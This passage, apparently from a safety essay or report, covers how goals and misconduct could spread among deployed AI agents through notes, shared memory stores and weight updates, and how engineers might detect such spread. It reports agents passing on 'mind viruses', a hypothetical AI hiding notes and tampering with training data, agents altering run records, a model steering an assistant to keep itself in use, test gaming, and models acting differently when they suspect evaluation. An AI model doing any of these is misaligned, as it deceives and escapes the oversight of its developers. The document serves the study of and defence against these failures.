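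The strategies also became more elaborate. One Claude agent in the tenth generation opened by giving 62 per cent of its resources, then weighed the recent behaviour of three earlier donors and gave less to anyone who had been stingy. So methods can accumulate among agents. But in every generation the agents were prompted to maximise their own resources, and generosity was a way of doing so. The software also did the copying and selecting, which deployed agents would have to do some other way.

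Copying is difficult if agents use their own words. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts along chains of 50 agents, which had to rephrase each text, continue it or take inspiration from it. The researchers then fitted a line relating a property of the last text, such as its toxicity, to the same property of the first:

$$x_{50} = a + b\,x_0$$

Differences between the starting texts persist if $b$ is near 1, but all the texts end up alike if it is near 0. The researchers call the point where the texts converge an attractor. With $b = 0.1$, for example, two texts that start 0.5 apart on the toxicity scale end only 0.05 apart. Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, and attractors were stronger for toxicity than for length. A goal that agents retell freely may therefore drift towards whatever the model tends to write, regardless of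 where it began.

In all these experiments, people supplied the goal or the task. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (2022) proposes agents that generate their own goals and turn what they learn from others into tools for thinking. That would be closer to how people form goals. Agents that only carry out assigned tasks have less opportunity to form goals this way.

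### Seven designs compared

The table compares seven ways of deploying a model by what each would contribute to a culture.

| Design | What survives | Whom it reaches | How exact the copy is | Who selects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless calls | Only the output | Whoever receives the output | Exact, if someone forwards it | The recipient | Discard the output |
| One long run with compaction | A summary, until the session ends | The same agent | Loose, because a model rewrites it | The model that writes the summary | End the session |
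| Private notes | What the agent writes down | Its later sessions, if they load the note | Exact once written, but often a paraphrase | The agent, then the search software | Delete or restore the notes |
| Self-editable instruction file | Standing instructions | All its later sessions | Exact until the agent edits it | The agent, sometimes its user | Restore the file and check the notes |
| Shared store | Entries, code and records | Every agent that reads them | Exact until an agent rewords them | Writers, search software, any reviewers | Delete the entry and everything derived from it |
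| Periodic fine-tuning on filtered logs | Tendencies in the weights | Every copy of the new model | Inexact, with no sentence to find | The developer's filters and graders | Return to older weights or retrain |
| Weight updates shared by all copies | Tendencies that keep changing | Every copy, perhaps within hours | Inexact, with no sentence to find | Mostly automatic rewards from live work | Return to older weights and lose later learning |

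All of these designs exist in products now. Claude Code compacts long runs and keeps private notes, OpenClaw agents can edit SOUL.md, and Anthropic and Tencent both offer shared memory. Developers also train new models on users' logs, as Anthropic announced in 2025. Cursor first made frequent weight updates from live use to its autocomplete model. In March 2026 it reported doing the same for Composer, the model behind its coding agent, with new versions several times a day. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* still treated such updates in May 2026 as a speculative future route for misalignment to spread.

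A stateless agent can influence others but keeps nothing, while an agent with private notes keeps what it learns but needs another channel to share it. Agents that exchange messages and edit their own instructions can both keep and share what they learn. An entry in a shared store can also outlast the agent that wrote it, and newcomers can build on it without meeting the writer. Of the designs in use, a long-lived store that many different agents read and revise seems closest to a human culture. It would still need to preserve different goals, and some would have to last or spread more than others. Such differences are unlikely to arise in a store that holds only pricing code and test results.

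Shared weight updates reach the most copies, but they also make the copies more alike, and a culture depends on differences among its members. If every copy learns the same thing at once, the system behaves more like one individual learning than like a population. Giving copies different tasks and prompts would preserve some variety, as would competition between companies' models.

### How many contacts an idea needs

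Suppose an agent carrying an idea meets $k$ new agents and passes the idea to each with probability $p$. It creates $kp$ new carriers on average, so the idea grows if $k$ is greater than $1/p$. Papadopoulos and colleagues state this rule for their chain of agents, and their results give a value for $p$. In the experiments with concrete actions, 88 per cent of infected agents held the idea in SOUL.md and infected a new agent 55 per cent of the time. The other 12 per cent held it only in other files and succeeded 17 per cent of the time. Together,

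$$p = 0.88 \times 0.55 + 0.12 \times 0.17 \approx 0.50$$

so the threshold is about two contacts. At exactly two, the number of carriers would barely change from one generation to the next. With three, each carrier would infect 1.5 others on average, and a single carrier would lead to about 60 in the tenth generation. Chance still matters at the start. With three contacts each, the idea would die out about one time in four, usually because the first few carriers failed to pass it on.

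This threshold is low, but the estimate of $p$ comes from conditions that favoured spreading. The researchers had selected the texts for their ability to spread, and the agents had little else to do and were already connected to a partner. In the copy of Moltbook, ordinary posts never infected a second reader. An idea that nobody had optimised for spreading would presumably have a much lower $p$, but no experiment has measured that value.

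The calculation also assumes that all agents are equally susceptible. If a share $v$ of the population is immune, because of a warning or because those agents run on a resistant model, and each new carrier preserves the original goal with probability $f$, then the number of agents with that goal grows only if

$$k\,p\,(1-v)\,f > 1$$

Take three contacts, a quarter of agents immune and an 80 per cent chance of preserving the goal. Each carrier then produces about 0.9 new carriers with the original goal, so the goal declines. Without the immune agents, or with perfect copying, it would have grown. (The text may continue to spread after the goal has gone, as it did in some of the ideological chains.)

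Carriers can also recover by losing the idea. If this happens with probability $r$ after each meeting, a carrier has $1/r$ meetings on average before it recovers, and the number of carriers grows only if $p$ is greater than $r$. The chain provides little evidence about $r$. When one carrier had several meetings, the software ran them in parallel from the same saved files, so the researchers didn't see whether an agent that had met one partner would still hold the idea when it met the next. They did find that agents with a warning often persuaded carriers to remove the idea.

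$k$ depends on the design. An agent in a team of six has at most five new contacts, however long the team runs, while a shared store can have thousands of readers. If 1,000 agents read each entry, the number of entries carrying an idea could double every generation even if only one reader in 500 adopted the idea and wrote another entry, as long as the search software kept finding the new entries.

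### Goals that motivate their own transmission

So far $p$ has been a property of the text, but an agent's goal could raise it too. Alex Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, argues that this makes long-term goals especially likely to spread. An agent with a goal that takes many months has a reason to make later agents share it, since they can continue the work, whereas an agent that only wants to finish today's task has little reason to care what later agents want. Long-term goals should therefore be more common among the goals that agents deliberately pass on than among the goals agents start with, even if they are rare at first. Many of them would be dangerous, because influence over people and other AI systems helps with almost any long-term goal.

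Mallen imagines an AI that sometimes dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does something trivial about this, such as replacing filler text with something more pleasant. Occasionally it writes a note, in a memory that people can't read, encouraging later copies to do more. After many such notes, the concern could become strong enough that the AI secretly tampers with the next model's training data. Tests before release might find nothing, since the concern was rare then and grew through a long series of saved changes that testers couldn't easily recreate.

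But a motive to spread a goal doesn't guarantee that the goal will take over. Suppose one session in 1,000 develops the goal independently, and each session with the goal passes it to an average of 0.5 later sessions. By the formula used earlier for Moltbook, the share of sessions with the goal settles at two in 1,000. Transmission has doubled the share, but the goal is still rare. The share would keep growing only if each session with the goal passed it to more than one later session on average.

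Das, Tay and colleagues came closest to testing the argument with an experiment in which one agent left memories for another. They found that a prompt describing only values, with no stated goal, can sometimes motivate an agent to recruit a successor. However, they used prompts selected for this effect and didn't compare long-term goals with short-term ones. Most of the evidence from mind viruses is less relevant, because those texts contained an explicit request for each agent to pass them on. A better test would give some agents a goal that ends with their task and others a goal that continues afterwards, then count how often each kind of goal reaches later agents without any instruction to spread it.

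The OpenAI incident shows that agents with short-term aims can also recruit others. The agent that started the message board was only trying to pass one test, but its notes helped a new agent organise many others. The company gave each new agent a similar task, so the aim didn't need to spread through the board.

An AI system can also advance another system's goal without adopting that goal. The 2026 post *towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, by a research fellow working with the UK AI Security Institute, describes a model that wants to keep itself in use but can't edit the necessary settings. The model tells a trusted assistant that leaving the settings alone would be risky, and the assistant changes them in good faith. In Mallen's argument, by contrast, the later agent has to want the goal enough to pass it on again.

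In May 2026, Mallen called the spread of goals during use the most plausible near-term way for AI systems to become consistently hostile to their developers, while judging it "still quite unlikely". A goal that first appears during an ambitious real-world task doesn't have to get through most of a developer's tests, as a goal hidden since training would. Mallen also describes a route without persuasion, in which an agent could secretly start copies of itself inside an AI company and change other agents' memory files or system prompts, or alter the servers that run them.

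Mallen cites Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as an example of a trait spreading during deployment. The name spread through public text, but nothing suggests that Grok passed it on in order to achieve a long-term goal.

### Goals that change through work and reflection

An agent's goals could also change without another agent trying to influence them. Developers can remove examples that encourage bad habits while they train a model, but an agent that keeps learning in use gets its examples from its jobs. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and an agent that learns from customer ratings could likewise come to care more about the ratings than about the customers. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer service agent granted refunds for the sake of ratings, which may be an early example of this. If that lesson entered the model's weights, it might also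 affect unrelated jobs, and developers can't yet predict well how far such changes spread.

Agents could also form new goals through reflection. To carry out a difficult project, an agent has to ask whether each intermediate goal is worth pursuing, and it might ask the same about its standing instructions. It could then decide that several of its values are special cases of a broader one, which the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization. People sometimes do this when they move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. This can improve their values, for instance if they begin to care about animals, but an extreme version could lead someone to favour mass killing as a way to end suffering. Such a conclusion used to disappear when an agent's session ended, but an agent with persistent memory can save it, and other agents can read it if the memory is shared.

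Researchers disagree about how readily agents will question their most basic goals, and there is little evidence either way. In the desert simulation MICROVERSE, agents made small changes to their values, which may have been a return to the model's trained character. The agents in AI Village had a rule about trusting their collective experience, which is the kind of general principle that reflection might produce, but they still usually accepted correction from people.

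These routes could also combine. In the delivery-charges case, agent A might discover through its work that matched values pass the test. When it later reviews its notes, it might conclude that clients only pay for passing tests, and save this in the team's store. Agent C would then receive a general principle that nobody had argued for and goes well beyond the original job.

### Weak selection, resets, dilution and human choice

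One reason to doubt that goals will build up this way is that ordinary use exerts much weaker selection than training. Training repeatedly scores a model's attempts and adjusts its weights, whereas in ordinary use a note may survive only because nobody deletes it. Some of the evidence fits this. The influence in the Taiwanese recall study faded with each handoff, and the m/askmoltys campaign on Moltbook ended soon after its organisers stopped posting.

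But selection can sometimes be strong while a model is in use. In Vaid's experiments, a single accepted cheat in the shared file made cheating far more common. Cheating is a method, though, so the result doesn't show that selection among goals is equally strong. Selection against bad goals may also be weaker during use, because developers test a model less thoroughly after release than before. So the objection gives more reason to expect goals to change slowly than to expect the changes to be harmless.

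Resets are a stronger safeguard. Mallen agrees that a developer can almost always return an AI to its initial state, and suggests periodically deleting memories or dividing them into separate banks so that an idea in one can't reach the others. But Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that if an idea has infected much of a network, the remaining carriers can reinfect agents after a reset, so an operator would have to reset most agents at once or make them immune.

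Conventions would probably return in the same way. In the two-letter game, Llama 3.1 agents that failed to match in their first round then switched letters 97 per cent of the time, so a single agent reset within a settled population would probably rejoin the convention after one mismatch. A complete reset can also fail if the situation recreates the behaviour, as when OpenAI's agents reinvented the message board that the company had erased.

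The objection that ideas get diluted as they spread is a good one where agents retell them in their own words. The ideologies in the mind-virus chain usually weakened, and Perez and colleagues' attractors suggest that this happens to many kinds of text. The objection is weaker where software copies text exactly. In Das, Tay and colleagues' experiment, a saved goal often survived many unrelated sessions. Mind viruses that contained instructions to copy them word for word also kept more of their content. A design that combines exact storage with occasional rewriting might be best for building up goals over time, since perfect copying alone would produce no new versions to select from.

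People also delete memories, filter training data, approve code and decide which model to use next, so a goal that visibly harms them should be less likely to last. But they may keep a harmful goal if it comes with something useful, as when a function that games its test passes review. Some may even like the goal, as the users who spread spiral personas did. People also can't reject memories they never read, and Anthropic's dreaming process can reorganise shared memories without anyone reviewing the result.

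### Limited and readable updates

These safeguards all depend on how much an agent can change and whether anyone can read the changes. Claude Code's index of private notes is limited and readable, since the software loads only a fixed amount of plain text. A shared store that grows for years is readable but has no obvious limit. Continual weight updates could be open-ended and hard to read. After a few months, the agent might differ greatly from the one its developer tested, with no file showing how. Memories stored as a model's internal activations would also be hard to read, even if small.

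If an agent's updates are limited and readable, a developer can inspect and remove what it has learned, and tests done before release remain more informative. Readability helps less if the text is misleading. Weckbecker and colleagues passed on a preference through messages that didn't mention it, and the refund agent's notes could have looked like ordinary customer service records. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent that can access another machine could copy its notes and instruction file there and use them to start a new agent, without stealing the model's weights.

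Most influence between agents now has to pass through messages, files, summaries or code that people could in principle read. The post on misalignment continuation warns that monitoring all of these channels would be expensive and might conflict with privacy. If weight updates prove much better than text for difficult research, more companies may adopt them despite the loss of readability. They might use these agents only internally at first, where the agents could have access to the code and servers used to build later models. Other developers could release similar systems with downloadable weights, which anyone could continue to update.

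In May 2026, companies' published risk assessments had barely begun to cover misalignment that spreads during use. Of the five developers whose reports Mallen reviewed, only Anthropic explicitly discussed it, in its report on Claude Mythos. One of its main reasons for low concern was that the model wasn't good enough at planning and acting secretly over long periods. Mallen largely agreed, but expected that limitation to disappear soon. Anthropic would then need to show that its controls could stop the spread, or that the model's motives would remain stable in use.

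## How lasting changes could be detected

Suppose customers complain about wrong delivery prices, and an engineer wants to know whether the company's coding agents have changed. The engineer can search what the system has saved or test how the agents behave. Searching takes little effort and can suggest a cause, but only a test can show whether a line in a file affects the agents' behavior.

### Tracing saved text

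The engineer can start with the store's version history. If the store keeps every version of every entry, as Anthropic's does, the engineer can find the first version containing "passing tests is what counts" and see which session wrote it. The log of that session, if the company kept it, will include B's message in A's context. Without the log, the engineer has only an author and a date. The history also has to be stored where the agents can't edit it. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own runs, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

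Software can compare an instruction file with the last version that a person approved. A difference is weak evidence of a problem if agents may edit the file, as they are encouraged to do in OpenClaw. The operator could divide the file into a part that only people may change and a part for the agent, and treat any edit to the people-only part as a warning sign. Someone would still have to judge the edits to the agent's part.

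That is hard to do from the text alone. Das, Tay and colleagues had an AI auditor screen notes, and it missed many of the unwanted goals. To score their own results, they used a judge that knew which goal to look for and could compare the suspect note with notes an ordinary agent had written on the same task. This judge agreed with a person on all 24 notes they checked. An engineer usually wouldn't know which goal to look for, but could still have a fresh copy of A do the delivery job without B's message, then compare the two sets of notes.

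A record of who wrote each entry, such as the one *MAP-Graph* proposes, works best against outsiders. If agent A writes down agent B's principle, an accurate record names A, a trusted agent doing authorised work, so a check on origins would accept the entry. The record would also have to include what A had been reading, which quickly increases the number of possible sources. If agents have five other entries in their context whenever they write a new one, tracing an entry back three steps gives up to 125 possible sources. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, list traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents, but they describe practice for multi-agent systems as still under research.

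Redwood Research suggests also counting how often agents refer to a memory. Suppose 4 new entries repeat B's principle in the first week, then 9, 19 and 41 in the next three weeks. In a store of 10,000 entries, 41 is easy to overlook, but the number has more than doubled each week. Growth alone isn't suspicious, because a useful fact, such as the address of a new test server, might spread just as fast. It would be more worrying if the principle turned up in unrelated jobs, moved from notes into instruction files, or kept spreading after A had stopped writing. Counting covers the whole store without running any agents. However, it can miss an idea that agents reword, and it can't detect the hidden preference for an animal that Weckbecker and colleagues studied, because that preference contains nothing to count.

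Redwood Research also proposes asking the AI from time to time whether its memory shows signs of such spread. This is most likely to work early on, because once an idea is common enough to notice, an AI that has come to agree with it may choose not to report it.

### Running the same agent with different saved states

To find out whether the saved text contributes to misconduct, the engineer can turn off saving, as in SEABENCH, and run the same model on the same tasks with its current saved state, an earlier one, and none. Comparing the misconduct across these runs then suggests a cause.

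| Current state | Earlier state | No saved state | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | Something saved since the earlier date |
| High | High | Low | Something saved before the earlier date |
| High | High | High | The model or the tasks |
| Low | Low | High | Saved text that protects the agent, such as a warning |

The earlier state is useful for comparison because an agent with no notes lacks all the project information in the current agent's notes, as well as B's principle.

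A few runs are enough to detect a large effect, and Das, Tay and colleagues ran each case only eight times. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) tested whether a coding agent carries on in the same direction after compaction, with 15 to 70 runs per condition. The agent carried on in the same direction in all 15 runs without compaction, and much less often with two of the cruder compaction methods. But even 15 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of about 80 per cent.

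Smaller effects need far more runs. Let $p_1$ be the rate of misconduct without the saved state and $p_2$ the rate with it. The number of runs needed in each arm is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so when there is no real difference, the test gives a false positive only one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test detects a real difference of this size four times in five. For rates of 2 and 5 per cent, the formula gives about 585 runs in each arm, and a slightly more exact version gives 588. The engineer therefore needs about 590 runs in each arm, or 1,770 for all three states. With 70 runs in each arm, misconduct would have to rise from 2 to about 15 per cent for the test to detect the change reliably.

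Testing for a behaviour that is 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as many runs. Telling a rate of 0.02 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent takes some 61,000 runs in each arm. Even after 590 runs with no misconduct, the true rate could be 0.5 per cent. At that rate, a company with a million sessions a month would have 5,000 cases a month.

To detect rare behaviour, it is better to choose tasks that bring it out, such as coding tasks where an agent can pass the tests without writing correct code. A few dozen of these may reveal more than thousands of ordinary tasks. They wouldn't show how often agents game tests in normal work, but they could show that the saved state makes agents more willing to do it.

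The choice of which agents to test matters just as much. Suppose B's principle has reached one agent in 100 and raises that agent's misconduct rate from 2 to 60 per cent. The average across all the agents rises only to about 2.6 per cent, and detecting that rise takes about 10,000 runs in each arm. Testing an affected agent by itself takes about a dozen runs in each arm. Even an imperfect search of the saved text could therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, by showing which agents to test first.

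Removing 1,000 entries one at a time to find the one responsible, with 590 runs for each, would take 590,000 runs. If a single entry is responsible, the engineer can remove half of them, see whether misconduct falls, and keep halving the remaining candidates. That takes about ten rounds and 5,900 runs, plus one arm with every entry left in. Each round should be larger, though, because at 80 per cent power the engineer would get all ten right only about three times in ten. The method fails if A and C have both saved the principle, because removing one note leaves the other in place. A record of which entries derive from which would let the engineer remove related notes together.

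### Comparing versions of a model

If developers have trained a model on the agents' logs, a lasting change may be in the weights, with no entry in the agents' files to remove. Developers can check for this by saving each version of the weights and running the same tests on all of them, with the files empty. They should run the tests with both the agents' system prompt and a blank one, because Nief and colleagues found that a preference learned under one prompt may not appear under another. They also have to keep the tests out of the training data, or a new version may do well only because it has seen them.

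Developers need to compare each new version with a fixed early version as well as its predecessor. If 30 successive updates each added 0.1 percentage points to the rate of misconduct, the rate would rise from 2 to 5 per cent. Detecting the first step alone would take about 315,000 runs of each version, but 590 of each would be enough to distinguish the last version from the original. A company that updates its model several times a day and checks only for sudden changes could miss the whole rise.

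Measurements inside the model can supplement these tests. To find a direction linked to a trait such as sycophancy, known as a persona vector, researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the average activations:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}, \qquad s = \frac{\langle \bar h_{\text{new}} - \bar h_{\text{old}},\, v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

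Here $\bar h_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{new}}$ are the average activations of two versions of the model on the same prompts, and $s$ is how far the new version has moved towards the trait. Every reply gives a number instead of a yes or no, so detecting a small shift can take fewer runs than detecting a change in behaviour.

But the researchers have to name the trait in advance, and they may not think to look for one like "cares about tests more than customers". The direction also comes from the old model and might mean something slightly different in the new one. As with distance from the Assistant persona, a shift along the direction doesn't necessarily mean the model has a new objective.

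Researchers can also look for changes without naming a trait in advance, by running both versions of the model on random text and comparing their activations over the first few words. After fine-tuning on a narrow subject, the difference contains a trace of that subject, and adding it to the model's activations makes the model write text resembling its training data. An AI investigator with access to these results identified the general aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only question the model, and it was over 30 times better at identifying the details. The method should work best on a model trained only on the influenced team's logs. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removes the trace, and a developer's real training set would contain a lot of ordinary work.

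### Why tests before release miss gradual changes

Developers do most of their testing before release, when an agent has no history. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that such tests can't fully predict how a system will behave in complex settings, and that competition encourages companies to release models before testing them thoroughly. For agents that keep learning, *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, argues against treating a system as fixed and assessing it only once. For example, a 50-round test of Shao and colleagues' customer service agent would have missed the change that occurred at about round 60.

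A developer could test the agent with a large set of invented memories. Redwood Research thinks this can reproduce the size of a real memory but not the way it formed. Over months of use, agents keep some entries, rewrite others and build on what they kept, and an idea may last because it suited many successive sessions. Invented memories haven't gone through this selection. They may also refer to files and colleagues that don't exist, which could make the agent suspicious.

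Memories that a model writes during testing aren't a good substitute either, since in use it may inherit notes from another model. In one scenario from Das, Tay and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on an unwanted goal in one of eight runs when another copy of the same model had written the memory, and in five of eight when the weaker GPT-5 Mini had written it. In most such pairs of models, the newer model nearly always acted on the goal if the researchers put that goal directly into its memory. It looked safe with its own notes mainly because it seldom wrote the goal down.

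The better alternative is to repeat the audit during use, with copies of real memories. For the comparison to be fair, the auditors would need:

- dated copies of the files, shared stores and repositories, taken together so that references between them still work
- the original weights and system prompt, and a set of tasks that stays the same from one audit to the next
- agents that have been in use for different lengths of time, including some chosen because their notes look unusual
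- a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as a change

The last item matters because repeated tests produce false alarms. Monthly comparisons at the 5 per cent level have a nearly even chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter threshold or a second round of tests would reduce this risk but require more runs.

The experiment would take considerable but not prohibitive time. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, a typical run without compaction took about an hour. At that rate, three arms of 590 runs each would take about 1,770 hours of agent time, though the runs could go in parallel. Staff may be harder to find because, as Redwood Research points out, the auditing team may be busy with the next model by then.

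### Testing each route separately

Developers can also test in advance how easily a model picks up misconduct from what it inherits. In September 2026, a research fellow working with the UK AI Security Institute proposed doing this for six routes:

- the agent's own history, which the tester writes so that the agent seems to have begun the misconduct itself
- a handoff summary, which the software loads after compaction
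- memory files, where a false description of the job could mislead an agent without giving it any instruction
- a shared repository, with comments, to-do items and small changes that may look harmless one at a time
- messages from another agent, which can reply to objections
- web pages that the agent finds while working

In each case, the tester records whether the agent continues the misconduct, corrects it or ignores it. The plan extends UK AISI's first tests of this kind, which used only the first route and found that some Claude models continued sabotage they hadn't started. A model that resists a stranger's message may still act on its own memory file, so testing the same idea through all six routes would show which one most needs monitoring.

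The fellow also wants to find out how many compactions a misaligned state can survive, whether an agent can adopt the goal of passing it on, and whether well-behaved agents can correct misbehaving ones as easily as misbehaving agents can corrupt them. Preliminary results suggest that frontier models sometimes continue misconduct and sometimes pass it on. The fellow expected to release the full evaluation within weeks.

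The history route is less reliable if the model notices that its history has been altered. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models can tell, more often than chance, when somebody has inserted or edited text in what should be their own past output. In a test, a model might refuse to continue sabotage because it recognises that the sabotage isn't its own work, yet continue sabotage that it had actually drifted into. The paper advises evaluators to measure this ability alongside the results. Some of the other routes may arouse less suspicion, since a repository or a message normally contains other agents' work.

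All six tests start from finished material, so they measure how susceptible a model is. They can't show whether an agent already in use has changed, or what its memory will contain after six months.

### What companies disclose

Of the five companies whose reports Redwood Research reviewed in May 2026, only Anthropic discussed misalignment spreading during use. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the wider risk of losing control of an AI. The system cards for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had no substantive analysis of that risk, although OpenAI's contained more of the relevant evidence, such as evidence about monitoring.

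Mallen thought Anthropic's discussion was largely good but noted that the report's overall conclusions never referred to it. Mallen proposed that Anthropic add spread between running copies to its list of ways serious harm could come about, since the nearest existing entry covers only copies that an AI starts secretly. Mallen also proposed assessing whether a model's motives stay stable throughout its use, rather than assuming they remain as they were at release.

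A company might reply that it has never seen such spread in earlier models, so a slightly better model in similar conditions is unlikely to show it. Mallen finds this argument somewhat reasonable if the conditions really are similar, but expects it to weaken as models get better at planning and stealth. The argument also depends on how thoroughly the company checked. If it tested its agents only at release, or compared each version only with the one before, it could have missed a slow change. Another possible reply is that early attempts would be clumsy and easy to catch, because an AI wouldn't be planning when to start. Mallen answers that an AI with no good opportunity might not try at all, so the first attempts could come when they are likely to succeed.

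Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published later in the year, has sections on monitoring and prevention, and on models that recognise tests or deliberately underperform. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives its alignment risk assessment as a set of changes from the previous assessment. Comparing one release with the last is useful, but Mallen's second proposal calls instead for comparing a model at release with the same model after months of work.

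### Agents that suspect a test

All the behavioural tests rely on the assumption that an agent acts in a test as it would at work, and that assumption is becoming harder to defend. 凤凰网, citing a December 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and that OpenAI found its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

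A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic's narrower measure for Mythos 5.2 counts audit transcripts in which investigators find signs inside the model that it took the situation for a test and that this influenced a real choice. They found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that this measure still doesn't show the size or direction of the influence.

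A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can have a very large effect on its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34 to 7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1. The result comes from one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the 27-point drop is nine times the smallest difference that 590 runs per arm can detect.

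Suspicion of a test could also make saved states seem to differ in their willingness to cheat when they don't. An agent with months of notes may think it is doing real work, while the same agent with empty files may guess that it is in a test. Suppose the notes don't affect its willingness to cheat, but it suspects a test in 20 per cent of runs with them and 60 per cent without. At Fable 5.2's two rates, it would then cheat in about 29 per cent of runs with the notes and 18 per cent without. The engineer might conclude that the notes had corrupted the agent, when they had only made it less likely to suspect a test.

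Researchers can measure how much a model's suspicion of being tested matters by running every saved state both with and without a line about testing, but this doubles the number of runs. Das, Tay and colleagues discarded any run in which the model's private reasoning showed that it suspected a test. If 96 per cent of runs showed such suspicion, getting 590 usable ones would take nearly 15,000, and the remaining runs might not be typical. This method would also miss any suspicion that did not appear in the reasoning.

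Misconduct is still evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. In a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. The institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they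 tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Shared memories, unreadable updates and private data

Watching agents at work avoids some of the problems of artificial tests. But if the AI that monitors agent C reads the same shared store, it may read A's note too and conclude that matching the test values is how this team works. Redwood Research suggests running the monitor without those memories. The monitor would then judge C's function on its merits, but it might miss problems that only someone who knows the project would recognise. It would also need more computation, because it couldn't reuse what the agent had already computed.

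Monitors also rely on agents putting their reasoning into words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems in their tests that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. An agent may therefore reach a new conclusion about its job without recording the reasoning in its log.

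Detection is harder when an agent stores activations instead of sentences, because the engineer can't search for B's principle or count how often it recurs. The engineer can still delete the whole memory, or remove stored items in groups, and compare behaviour. Isolating the effect of one exchange is harder still when the weights are updated frequently. The developer can go back to an older version, but separating that exchange's effect from everything else in the same update would mean repeating the training without the exchange.

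Developers can search logs on a very large scale, but even a large search can miss incidents if it leaves out relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had reached real systems during tests. The scan found three incidents but missed a fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, for Claude to review. This second scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A filter like this needs a definite marker to look for, such as a web address. A gradual change in what agents value has no such marker, so detecting it might require a model to review far more than 2 per cent of the logs.

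The most informative material is also the most private. A personal assistant's memory can contain its owner's emails and medical details, and a company's shared store can contain customer records and unreleased code. Developers often can't read their business customers' data, so they may never see the memories that changed an agent. Customers could run the tests themselves and report only the rates of misconduct, but each could study only its own agents. A change that affected one agent in 100 might appear too rarely at any single customer for anyone to notice.
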